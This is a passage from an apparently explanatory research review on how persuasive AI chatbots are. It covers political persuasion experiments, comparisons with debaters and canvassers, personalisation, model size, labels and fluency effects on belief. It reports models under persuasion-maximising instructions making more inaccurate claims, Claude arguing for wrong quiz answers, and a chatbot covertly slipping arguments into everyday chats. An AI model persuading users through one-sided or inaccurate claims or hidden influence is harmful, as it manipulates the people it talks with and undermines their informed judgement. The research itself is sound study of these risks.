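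| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4, second experiment | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

Averaged over all models, the information instruction made no clear difference. Chen and colleagues conclude that it helps Claude and Grok and harms GPT. The evidence for harm is stronger, because GPT-4.1's loss of 4.4 percentage points was outside sampling error, while the gains for Claude and Grok in the first experiment were less than one point and well within it.

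To find out why, Chen and colleagues had another model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Citing sources and numbers was not associated with attitude change. Urging people to act, for example by calling a state representative, was most strongly associated with it, and GPT-5 did this unusually often under the plain instruction. These are correlations, and a model may make such appeals mainly to people who already seem receptive.

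The results are compatible if a model needs some evidence to persuade but newer models already provide enough without being instructed to. No experiment has tested this directly, so the claim that more information makes a chatbot more persuasive is contested. Connected teams have repeated the narrower finding that banning facts and reasoning weakens persuasion.

### More claims, more errors

Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. On a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims above 50 out of 100, the researchers' threshold for counting a claim as accurate.

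Accuracy fell in many of the conditions that increased persuasion. Under the information instruction, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. For GPT-4.5, accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The reward model also reduced the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

False claims were probably a by-product of this, not the reason people changed their minds. Telling a Llama model to use made-up information did not make it more persuasive, but the test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Lin and colleagues also found no association between accuracy and persuasiveness. In all three countries, models arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims but were no more persuasive.

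Training the Llama models to imitate successful conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 percentage points and left their persuasiveness about the same, so the trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness is not inevitable.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how far a chatbot could move attitudes by combining the most persuasive model, instruction and training. The average shift was 15.9 points, and 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. The models made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate. In the average condition they made 5.6, of which 16% were inaccurate. That is about seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one, but also about 16 accurate claims instead of five. The finding that more persuasive conditions tend to be less accurate comes from a single study.

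### From attitudes to actions

Moving a slider on a survey takes almost no effort, so a change in stated attitudes may not lead to action. Hackenburg and another group of colleagues tested this in two experiments with 14,779 people, using real petitions and donations. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that in the first experiment, people who discussed a petition with a persuasive model were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it than people in a control group. The effects were comparable to, and often larger than, those in earlier experiments with human canvassers and direct messages.

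But the conversations' effects on support for a petition were uncorrelated with their effects on signing it. One reason this can happen is that signing is a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a conversation raises one person's support for nuclear disarmament from 20 to 35 and another's from 80 to 82. The first person's attitude has changed much more, but only the second is likely to sign.

Signing a petition also depends on things an attitude scale does not measure, such as whether the person thinks a signature will achieve anything. A conversation can change that belief without changing the person's view of the issue. The information that prompts action may also differ from the information that changes attitudes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites the petition research as evidence that conversations packed with information are less effective at producing political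 action. Its own experiment on charitable giving used concrete facts about what a donation would accomplish.

Attitudes can also change more than behaviour. In the conspiracy experiments, some models made people much more confident in a theory but hardly more willing to post in favour of it. Researchers therefore can't predict an effect on behaviour from an effect on attitudes, and have to measure both. The evidence for an effect on petition signing comes from a single study.

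### What makes the effect shrink

Lin and colleagues found smaller effects among people who trusted AI less and among those who were more involved in politics, although both groups still changed their views. This comparison is between different people, so it does not show that lowering someone's trust would make them harder to persuade. DiGiuseppe and Robison's 2026 article in *PNAS Nexus* reports that perceived political bias makes a chatbot less persuasive.

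A short warning can greatly reduce how far a chatbot moves political attitudes. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before the conversation, some participants read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, may present information selectively, and can be prompted to persuade or manipulate. The models then argued about housing policy in one experiment and about one of 15 political questions in the other.

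The warnings reduced attitude change by 48% (interval 37% to 60%), or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the model would take did not significantly increase the reduction. General trust in generative AI did not fall significantly, so the warnings did not simply turn people against the technology. Some participants may have hidden a change of mind because admitting it after a warning would look foolish, in which case the true effect of the warnings is smaller. The result comes from a single study.

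It seems to conflict with *Just the Facts*, in which telling participants that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference to their belief in a conspiracy theory. But that experiment was too small to rule out a reduction of half. Its message was also different. It announced the model's aim but did not say that the model's information might be one-sided. Lin's participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, and their preferences still moved, so knowing the aim does not by itself prevent persuasion.

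Participants in all of these experiments had agreed to talk, but outside a survey the effect also depends on whether people have a persuasive conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot that slipped arguments into everyday conversations moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of a single openly persuasive conversation.

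## Are chatbots more persuasive than people, and do personalisation and model size matter?

In late 2022, Bai and colleagues found that messages from GPT-3 changed attitudes about as much as messages from ordinary people. Researchers have since tested live conversations, much stronger models, and comparisons with champion debaters. AI is now clearly more persuasive in some of these comparisons, though its speed may explain this better than its skill.

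### The average of the early experiments

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found that language models and people were about equally persuasive on average. Its search for experiments up to May 2025 that compared a language model directly with human persuaders found seven eligible studies, with 12 separate comparisons and 17,422 participants. The average difference (*g*) was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

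The individual results varied a lot around that average. The I² statistic, which estimates the share of variation beyond what chance would produce, was 76%. AI probably did better than people in some settings and worse in others, so an average near zero may not describe any single setting well.

Hölbling and colleagues also checked for publication bias in two ways, though neither check is decisive with only 12 comparisons. Egger's test, which looks at whether small studies give systematically different results from large ones, was significant (*p* = 0.018). This can happen when researchers publish small studies only if the results are striking, but also when the small studies differ from the large ones in other ways. The two smallest comparisons, with 300 people each, both came from one experiment on debates with GPT-4, whereas the three largest used other models and supplied more than 70%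 of the participants. The second method, which estimates how many studies are missing from the literature, found none.

Model, format and topic together explained 82% of the differences between studies, but the analysis estimated six numbers from only 12 results. It also found GPT-3 models more persuasive relative to people than GPT-4 models were, which is hard to believe. All five comparisons with GPT-3 models used a single message and all three with Claude used a conversation, so it is hard to separate the effect of a better model from the effect of a different format.

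One of the seven studies paid both the human persuaders and the people they were trying to persuade to do well. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) paired people taking a ten-question quiz with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader. Each question had two possible answers, and persuaders were randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when their partner chose the answer they had argued for.

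Quiz takers chose the answer their persuader argued for 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% of the time with a person. Someone who ignored the persuader would have chosen it about half the time, so Claude's influence was nearly twice as large. Claude's lead was 10.3 percentage points when the persuader argued for the wrong answer and 3.5 points for the right answer, which most people needed little persuading to choose. Claude's influence faded as the quiz went on, unlike that of the human persuaders.

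Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, did not find that a chatbot was more persuasive than a person. Their main experiment, in Hebrew, had 200 participants. Some of them discussed five Israeli policy questions on Telegram with either a person or a GPT-4 bot. Participants changed 19.2% of their answers after talking to the bot and 23.6% after talking to a person. Each group had only 50 participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

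### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports the most demanding comparison so far, with four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. Kobi Hackenburg, who led the large British study of political persuasion, also led this one. The human persuaders included randomly recruited laypeople, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance and competed for £1,000 bonuses. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

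The first three experiments covered ten British policy issues and measured attitudes from 0 to 100. In the first two, the AI moved attitudes an average of 13.9 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. The debaters moved attitudes 6.0 points less than the AI did. In the third, 19 canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, moved attitudes 5.9 points less than the AI did (interval 4.3 to 7.5).

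In the second experiment, before the canvassers took part, Hackenburg's team gave debaters a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results and see what the AI would have said at key moments. The team also created a restricted AI whose messages were about as long as a debater's and took about as long to arrive.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
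|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI restricted to human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Less than 1 | – |

The coached debaters and the restricted AI were equally persuasive, which suggests that the unrestricted AI was more persuasive than the debaters because it wrote much more, much faster. The restriction changed both length and speed, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Length is the more likely explanation, since the restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation and the unrestricted one made about 37.

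The chat software put the human persuaders at a further disadvantage because they could not paste prepared paragraphs or type while waiting for a reply. People also speak much faster than they type, so the AI's lead might be smaller in a spoken argument, which the experiments did not test.

In the fourth experiment, 2,888 people had a conversation and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a control conversation, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. The AI's advantage therefore extended to behaviour, though only for a small sum that participants had just received.

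Most of the effect on attitudes was temporary. In September 2026, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated their attitudes again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. The AI's effect was still larger, but by only 1.5 points. The effect on donations had also disappeared when participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later. The researchers had not preregistered these follow-ups.

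### Why the two results need not conflict

Five of the 12 comparisons in the meta-analysis used models from the GPT-3 family, which were far weaker than the models tested against the debaters in the expert experiments.

Format probably matters as well. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message, which a human author can take hours to write. An AI gains nothing from writing a message of the same length in seconds. In a live typed conversation, it can say several times as much as its opponent, and the restricted AI lost this advantage.

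The human opponents differed too, but their skill can't explain the change, because the AI's clearest wins came against the more skilled ones. A better explanation is that the debaters had to compose everything live, while some of the earlier human messages were finished texts, including a public health authority's messages about vaccines.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), one of the seven studies in the meta-analysis, fits this account. The researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of a debate, which was less than its human opponents wrote. GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than people unless it received personal information about its opponent.

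The broad claim that AI is more persuasive than people is contested. The narrower claim that a capable model is more persuasive than people in typed conversation has better support. The quiz experiment and the expert experiments both found this, but Luke Hewitt and Ben Tappin worked on both, so its label is "repeated by connected teams". Walter's smaller experiment on immigration found no significant difference between GPT-4o and a paid human persuader. Only one study found that AI outperformed debaters and canvassers, and the tie with the restricted AI comes from that same study.

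### Fitting the message to the person

A language model can write a different message for every voter or customer, and early experiments suggested that this would make it more persuasive. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT and its predecessor GPT-3 write adverts and political appeals to suit particular personalities or moral values. In seven experiments with 1,788 people, participants often preferred the messages that matched them. For example, extraverts preferred an iPhone advert written for extraverts. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) reported four studies supporting the same idea for political adverts.

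In most of their experiments, Matz and colleagues asked people how effective a message seemed rather than measuring whether it changed their minds. In the preregistered experiment, each of 320 people saw one version of an iPhone advert and one version of a speech about climate change. They rated matched messages as more effective, but matching made no significant difference to how much they said they would pay for the phone or donate to the politician.

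Salvi and colleagues measured changes of opinion directly in an experiment where 900 people held ten-minute debates against another person or GPT-4. Half of the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than in debates between two people without it. In a simpler analysis, the difference was about a third of a point on a five-point scale. When GPT-4 didn't have the information, the odds were 22% higher than with a human opponent, but this difference was not statistically significant. Human opponents were no more persuasive when they had the information.

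The original paper also concluded that GPT-4 was more persuasive with personal information than without it (*p* = 0.04). *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) reported that this figure was a calculation error and that the correct value was 0.07. The experiment still shows that GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive than people, but not that the information was the reason. The corrected interval runs from 3% lower odds to 128% higher odds, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much personalisation helps.

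Two other teams tested personalisation directly, and neither found an advantage. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 up to nine political and demographic facts about each reader. Its tailored messages moved attitudes by 4.8 points on average across four issues, compared with 6.2 for a generic message, and the difference was not significant. Adding more facts about the reader did not help. Messages tailored to the wrong characteristics moved attitudes by 3.1 points, not significantly less than correctly tailored ones.

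Teeny and Matz, two of the researchers behind the earlier positive results, warned in a letter that this result did not prove AI cannot make personalised messages more persuasive. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed and noted that they had tested only one model and one way of instructing it.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments run in May 2024 with 3,681 Americans, one on immigration and one on politics in the classroom. GPT-4 wrote a generic message, wrote one tailored to the reader's background and views, or held a six-turn conversation. Nearly all of these approaches moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The tailored message was not clearly more persuasive than the generic one, although the experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about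 2 points.

The claim that tailoring messages to demographic data gives a sizeable advantage in changing political attitudes is therefore "tested and not found". A small advantage remains possible, since personal information added less than half a point in the large British study. There is better evidence that people prefer messages suited to their personality, but Matz and colleagues' results do not show that such messages change beliefs more.

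Demographic facts may help so little because they don't reveal much about why a person holds a view. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have assumed everyone in a group held the group's most common opinion, which could make a tailored message seem stereotyped. Earlier research also suggests that political messages tend to move different groups by similar amounts.

The conspiracy experiments used a different kind of personalisation, in which the model responded to the reasons each person had written down. This may help explain the experiments' large effects.

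In Argyle and colleagues' conversations, GPT-4 could respond to whatever people said, yet it was no more persuasive than a single generic message. The British study did find an advantage for conversation. But neither these studies nor the conspiracy experiments isolated the effect of answering a person's stated reasons, so none of the five labels fits the claim about that effect yet.

### Bigger models

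*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger models are more persuasive, using 24 models and 25,982 Americans in spring 2024. It measured size by the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. The 22 open models ranged from 70 million to 72 billion parameters, and the researchers gave all of them the same extra training in following instructions. The other two, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, were leading commercial models of unknown size. Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten policy issues.

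A message from a model of average size moved attitudes by 5.8 points. Persuasiveness rose by about 2.9 points for each tenfold increase in parameter count (1.26 points for each one-unit increase in its natural logarithm). Returns therefore diminish with size, since going from 7 billion parameters to 70 billion adds about 2.9 points, but gaining another 2.9 takes 700 billion. Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, was not significantly less persuasive than Claude 3 Opus.

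A curve that levels off fitted the results slightly better than this steady logarithmic rise. On that curve, a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than one point more persuasive than one with 300 billion. Another curve, which fitted less well, would allow a gain of perhaps 5 points.

The smallest models may have been less persuasive because some wrote garbled text, drifted off the topic or argued for the wrong side. When the researchers adjusted for these failures, size no longer significantly predicted persuasiveness. The commercial models wrote coherent messages on the right topic every time, so they could not improve in this respect. This analysis was exploratory, and larger models may also differ in ways that nobody measured.

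Tests of later models have shown that a model can become more persuasive without getting larger. In the British study, a reward model made a small Llama model as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. The gap in persuasiveness between the study's two versions of GPT-4o was also larger than the gain from a tenfold increase in size in the 24-model experiment. The finding that single messages gain less and less persuasiveness as models get larger comes from only one study, but the British study does not contradict it, because the British study tested conversations.

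### Labels and perceived origin

Lawmakers have proposed labelling AI-generated content, partly in the hope that people will read it more critically. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. Some participants saw a label saying an expert AI model wrote it, some saw a label saying a human policy expert wrote it, and some saw no label. The messages moved attitudes by 9.7 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to this effect. Of the participants who saw a label, 92% believed it, so disbelief can't explain the result.

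The AI's supposed nationality may not matter much either. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 Americans debate GPT-4o, which was given an invented name and introduced as either American or Chinese. Before the conversation, participants trusted the "Chinese" model's intentions less, though not its competence. Attitudes then changed by about the same amount in both groups.

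Some evidence suggests that people respond differently to an argument when they believe it comes from an AI. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026) reports that people who knew or suspected that AI was involved were more critical of its arguments. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, however, people who thought their opponent was an AI moved further towards its side. This is only a correlation, and some people may have guessed that their opponent was an AI because its arguments were good.

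The claim that an AI label weakens persuasion is rated "tested and not found". The claim about national origin has the same rating, but that rating is based on a much smaller experiment. Orchinik and Rand roughly halved attitude change by warning people that a chatbot's information could be inaccurate or one-sided, whereas a label only identifies who wrote the message.

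## Does fluent wording make AI answers more believable?

Language models write fluently on almost any subject, whether or not the content is right. In 2023 the psychologist Celeste Kidd and the AI researcher Abeba Birhane argued in *Science* that this could distort what people believe. People signal doubt by pausing, correcting themselves and using phrases such as "I think". Generative models gave confident answers without these signals, so Kidd and Birhane expected a model's errors to mislead people more than a person's errors would. They based this hypothesis on older psychology research and reported no new experiment.

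According to the argument about wording, people believe AI text more than its content deserves because statements that are easy to process seem truer, and AI text is easier to process than the text it replaces. Psychologists call the ease with which someone reads or understands a statement "processing fluency". Most of the evidence about it comes from experiments that didn't involve AI.

### Repetition makes statements seem truer

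Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino reported in 1977 that people rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read trivia statements that few of them could confirm or reject, then rate how true those statements and some new ones are. They give the repeated statements higher ratings. The usual explanation is that a second reading takes less effort, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

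Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), in *The truth about the truth*, combined 51 studies and measured the effect of repetition in two ways. People rated the same statement 0.39 standard deviations truer at the second encounter than at the first, and they rated repeated statements about 0.5 standard deviations truer than new ones.

A newer meta-analysis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026), covered 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found a slightly smaller effect. Small studies tended to report larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias. After correction for this, the effect was 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). Few of the studies were preregistered, but those with a low risk of bias did not give significantly different results from the rest.

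Recent preregistered experiments have also found the effect. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) analysed data from 567 people and found it immediately after the first reading, as well as a day, a week and a month later. *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* (Bowes and Fazio, 2026) repeated another team's experiment, with 296 Americans. An earlier reading raised truth ratings from 2.80 to 2.95 for false trivia and from 2.83 to 2.91 for conspiracy theories, on a scale from 1 to 6.

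Those changes are small. On a 0–100 scale they would be 3 points and 1.6 points, while conversations with GPT-4 Turbo lowered belief by 12 to 17 points in the original conspiracy experiments. More repetition has a larger effect. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) found that the more often people saw a statement, up to 27 times, the truer it seemed to them. *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time* (De Keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues, 2025) found, from 108,600 judgements collected over 33 days, that some people are consistently more susceptible to repetition than others.

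The finding that repetition makes statements seem truer has been independently replicated, but it is less certain that repetition does this by making them easier to read. Ye and colleagues describe a rival account in which repetition strengthens the links in memory between a statement's concepts, so that the statement fits better with what the person already knows. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer once has seen no repetition, so the repetition experiments support a claim about smooth wording only if repeated statements seem true because they are easier to read.

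### Legibility has a weaker record

Changing how easy a statement is to read tests fluency more directly, because it doesn't involve repetition. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed participants statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. Participants judged the easy-to-read statements true significantly more often than chance, and the hard-to-read ones about as often as chance.

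Several later studies found the same pattern, but Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, did not. They ran two online experiments, one preregistered, to test the effect of colour contrast and a related theory that a statement seems especially true when it is unexpectedly easier to read than the ones before it. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the colours did change fluency, but neither the contrast nor a sudden switch in contrast affected judgements of truth. After combining their data with the published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect may be less robust than researchers had thought.

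The claim that legible statements seem truer is therefore disputed. *Processing of veracity cues* also notes that researchers have studied legibility much less than repetition.

Fluency from repetition and fluency from legibility also have different effects. In *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* (2015), participants learned to associate ease of processing with falsehood, but this was harder when the ease came from repetition than when it came from colour contrast. Strong evidence about repetition may therefore not apply to legibility, and neither kind of study tests sentence structure or word choice, the features that make AI prose smooth.

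### What failed in the research on fonts

The best-known fluency finding that failed to replicate concerns reasoning rather than belief. In 2007 Adam Alter and colleagues gave 40 Princeton students three maths problems with tempting wrong answers. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Students who read the problems in a hard-to-read font solved an average of 2.45, compared with 1.90 for those who read them in a normal font (*p* = 0.03). Alter and colleagues proposed that struggling to read the problems made people think harder.

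*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled that experiment with 16 replication attempts, for a total of 7,367 participants. The average score was 1.43 with the normal font and 1.42 with the hard-to-read one. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.06 fewer correct answers with the hard-to-read font to 0.05 more, which rules out a benefit close to the original half point. Of the 17 experiments, only the original found significantly better scores with the hard-to-read font.

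A single problem produced the whole original effect. In the normal-font group, 4 of 20 students solved it, compared with 16 of 20 in the other group. Among 300 other Princeton students, half solved it in normal conditions, so the normal-font group had probably done badly by chance. If its members had solved that problem at the usual rate, the original *p*-value would have been 0.36.

The claim that a hard-to-read font helps people solve problems with a tempting wrong answer is labelled "tested and not found". Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020) later found no benefit either, in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*. The experiments did not test whether people believe legible statements more. They also don't rule out other effects of fonts, since people took slightly longer over the hard-to-read problems, and Meyer and colleagues thought that such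 fonts may help memory.

The font experiments suggest that making a chatbot's answers harder to read would slow people down without helping them spot mistakes. This weakens the idea that designers could protect users from errors by using awkward text to make them reason more carefully.

### Is AI text easier to read?

In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants compared pairs of texts, one written by a person and one by a model. They found the AI text easier to read in about 70% of pairs, and they tended to assume that a person had written whichever text was easier to read.

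AI text can be more complex than human text. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) reports that AI-written articles were more complex and harder to read than human-written ones. The AI articles also expressed less certainty, contrary to the common view that AI text is always confident. In the quiz experiment that compared Claude with paid human persuaders, Liu and colleagues found that Claude's messages were longer and had more complex sentences.

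These results do not strictly contradict each other, because readability formulas count features such as long words and long sentences, while a reader's sense of ease also depends on organisation, grammar and a clear line of thought. Whether AI text is easier to read also depends on what it replaces. A chatbot's explanation may be easier to read than a journal article but harder than a friend's text message.

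Researchers disagree about whether AI text is generally easier to process. In the quiz, Claude's messages persuaded people more than the human persuaders' messages did, even though Claude's were more complex. This is some evidence against the fluency account, because the human persuaders should have had an advantage if simple sentences were the main cause of belief. Claude's messages may still have felt easy to follow, but Liu and colleagues' measures do not show that. The messages may also have been more persuasive because they contained more information, since experiments on information density suggest that content matters too.

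### Longer and more confident explanations

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested two features of style that often accompany fluency. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in January 2025 (UC Irvine, 2025). In the study, 301 Americans saw questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

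The first experiment used the models' ordinary explanations, and people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. If one correct and one incorrect answer were picked at random, a participant would have rated the correct one higher about 59% to 60% of the time, where 50% is guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained useful information about which answers were doubtful that was missing from the explanations.

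In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers changed the explanations. Each answer opened with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the median long explanation had 115 words and the median short one had 34, while an answer with no explanation had about nine.

For all three models, people gave higher ratings to answers when the model expressed more confidence. They also rated answers with long explanations higher than those with short ones, and answers with no explanation lowest. But longer explanations did not help them judge which answers were right. They ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none. The data were about four times as likely if length had no effect on this ability as if it had one.

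The finding that a longer explanation raises confidence without improving judgement comes from a single study, which did not separate the effect of length from that of content. A 115-word explanation usually contains more reasons than a 34-word one, and people may have responded to the reasons. That would be sensible if good reasons accompanied correct answers more often than incorrect ones, but in this experiment they evidently did not, at least not in a way participants could recognise.

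The effect of confident wording is less worrying, because developers can use it to help users. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a model that used confident wording only when its internal probability was high, by keeping only the ratings for which wording and probability matched. Participants' ratings then distinguished right answers from wrong ones better. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, probably because knowing that the model's answer is uncertain doesn't tell people the right answer. When participants rejected the model's choice, their own answer was right 33% of the time, while the model's was right 39% of the time.

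Companies that use a model to rewrite text could also change how confident it sounds. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), 129 people compared human-written scientific findings with AI versions of the same claims and chose which sounded more confident. The study measured how confident the writing seemed, but readers can notice a confident tone without finding the claim more believable.

### Does smooth wording itself raise belief?

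No published experiment appears to have varied the fluency of an AI answer while keeping its content, length and confidence the same. Until one does, none of the five labels fits the claim that fluency makes people believe AI text more than it deserves. Some recent studies come close to testing this claim.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, use the term "Fluency Trap" for trust in well-written falsehoods. Their 81 participants rated short academic summaries from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some summaries were true, and others were well-written fabrications, such as an account of silk production under a nonexistent "Hua Dynasty". Without labels, the fabricated summaries averaged 6.28 and the true ones 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One participant explained that the texts "sound believable and well written".

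People with no expertise could not recognise well-written made-up text in this result, but we can't tell whether the good writing was the reason, because nobody read a clumsy version of the same text. Someone who has never studied Chinese history might also believe a badly written paragraph about the made-up Hua Dynasty. The unlabelled true summary was about quantum computing, while the made-up texts were about silk and matcha tea, so differences between topics could have hidden a difference in how people judged true and false text.

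Participants did change their ratings in another condition, where a sidebar showed how many of the text's claims were supported by sources. The researchers made sure the sidebar was always correct. True texts then scored 8.08 and the invented one 3.93. People apparently rely less on a text's surface features when they have a clear sign of its accuracy, although a real tool would sometimes be wrong.

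*Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) tested fluency in video by making the speech or the picture less clear, or by putting sound and picture out of sync. Viewers rated messages with unclear speech as more credible than messages with either of the other flaws. The effect of clarity may therefore depend on what is unclear, and these results provide little evidence about written answers.

The largest synthesis of evidence about false AI content is a 2026 meta-analysis by the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific consortium. It combined 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants, according to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*. Participants in more recent studies considered AI-generated text more accurate and credible than participants in earlier studies did, but they were more sceptical of images and video.

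Valenzuela and Herasimenka, who both work with the IPIE, conclude in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (2026) that text is now the more immediate danger and that people often rate false AI text as more believable than true information. Better prose is one possible reason for the trend, but newer models also produce more plausible claims and better arguments. Comparing studies from different years cannot separate the effects of these changes, so the meta-analysis is evidence that people find AI text credible, but not that fluency is the reason. Most of its experiments also used fixed passages and took place in the United States or Western Europe.

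The same synthesis found that giving people information in advance, such as a reminder that AI systems make errors, lowered the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. But lower credibility ratings do not always mean less influence. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people in which a warning of this kind reduced general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the effect of a particular misleading article on people's reasoning.

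### Which predictions have researchers tested?

Kidd and Birhane's article makes several predictions beyond the one about fluent prose, and they have fared differently.

The article predicted that people would believe a model more because it gives no sign of doubt. Steyvers and colleagues' results support this, since participants were less confident in an answer when the model said it was unsure. The same experiment also shows that one of the article's premises, that models cannot communicate uncertainty, is out of date. Models can do so when instructed to, although they may not in an ordinary answer.

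Kidd and Birhane also predicted that repeated exposure to a model's fabrications would strengthen belief in them. Research on illusory truth strongly supports the general principle that repetition makes claims more believable. It does not show how often people encounter the same fabrication when using AI, or how much their belief changes as a result.

There is less evidence for their view that people adopt information more readily because they see a model as a knowledgeable agent. In the experiments on the misleading article, the article influenced readers regardless of whether they thought a person or an AI had written it. Gallegos and colleagues likewise found that AI and human labels did not significantly change how persuasive policy messages were. These studies used written passages, though, and a chatbot that talks like a person might seem more like an agent.

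Kidd and Birhane's most alarming prediction was that false beliefs acquired from AI would be hard to correct. Debunking reduced the misleading article's influence, and debunking combined with an advance warning eliminated it. Immediate corrections also worked in Costello and colleagues' experiments on promoting conspiracy theories. But Kidd and Birhane were concerned with people who ask a question while they are uncertain, receive a false answer and stop looking. These experiments did not follow any such people for months.

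Familiarity with an AI may even make people more resistant to it. Liu and colleagues found that quiz takers who had resisted a deceptive argument from Claude complied with Claude much less afterwards. They did not find this drop with human persuaders. All these experiments tested adults, so they don't show whether children are especially vulnerable, as Kidd and Birhane thought they would be.

### An experiment that would isolate fluency

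A good test would start with questions that a model answers correctly about half the time. Researchers would list every claim in each answer and then write several versions of the answer that differ in one feature.

| Feature | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Smooth or awkward sentences | Claims, word count and stated confidence |
| Length | Filler that adds no new claim | Claims, fluency and stated confidence |
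| Confidence | "I am sure" or "I am not sure" | Claims, word count and fluency |
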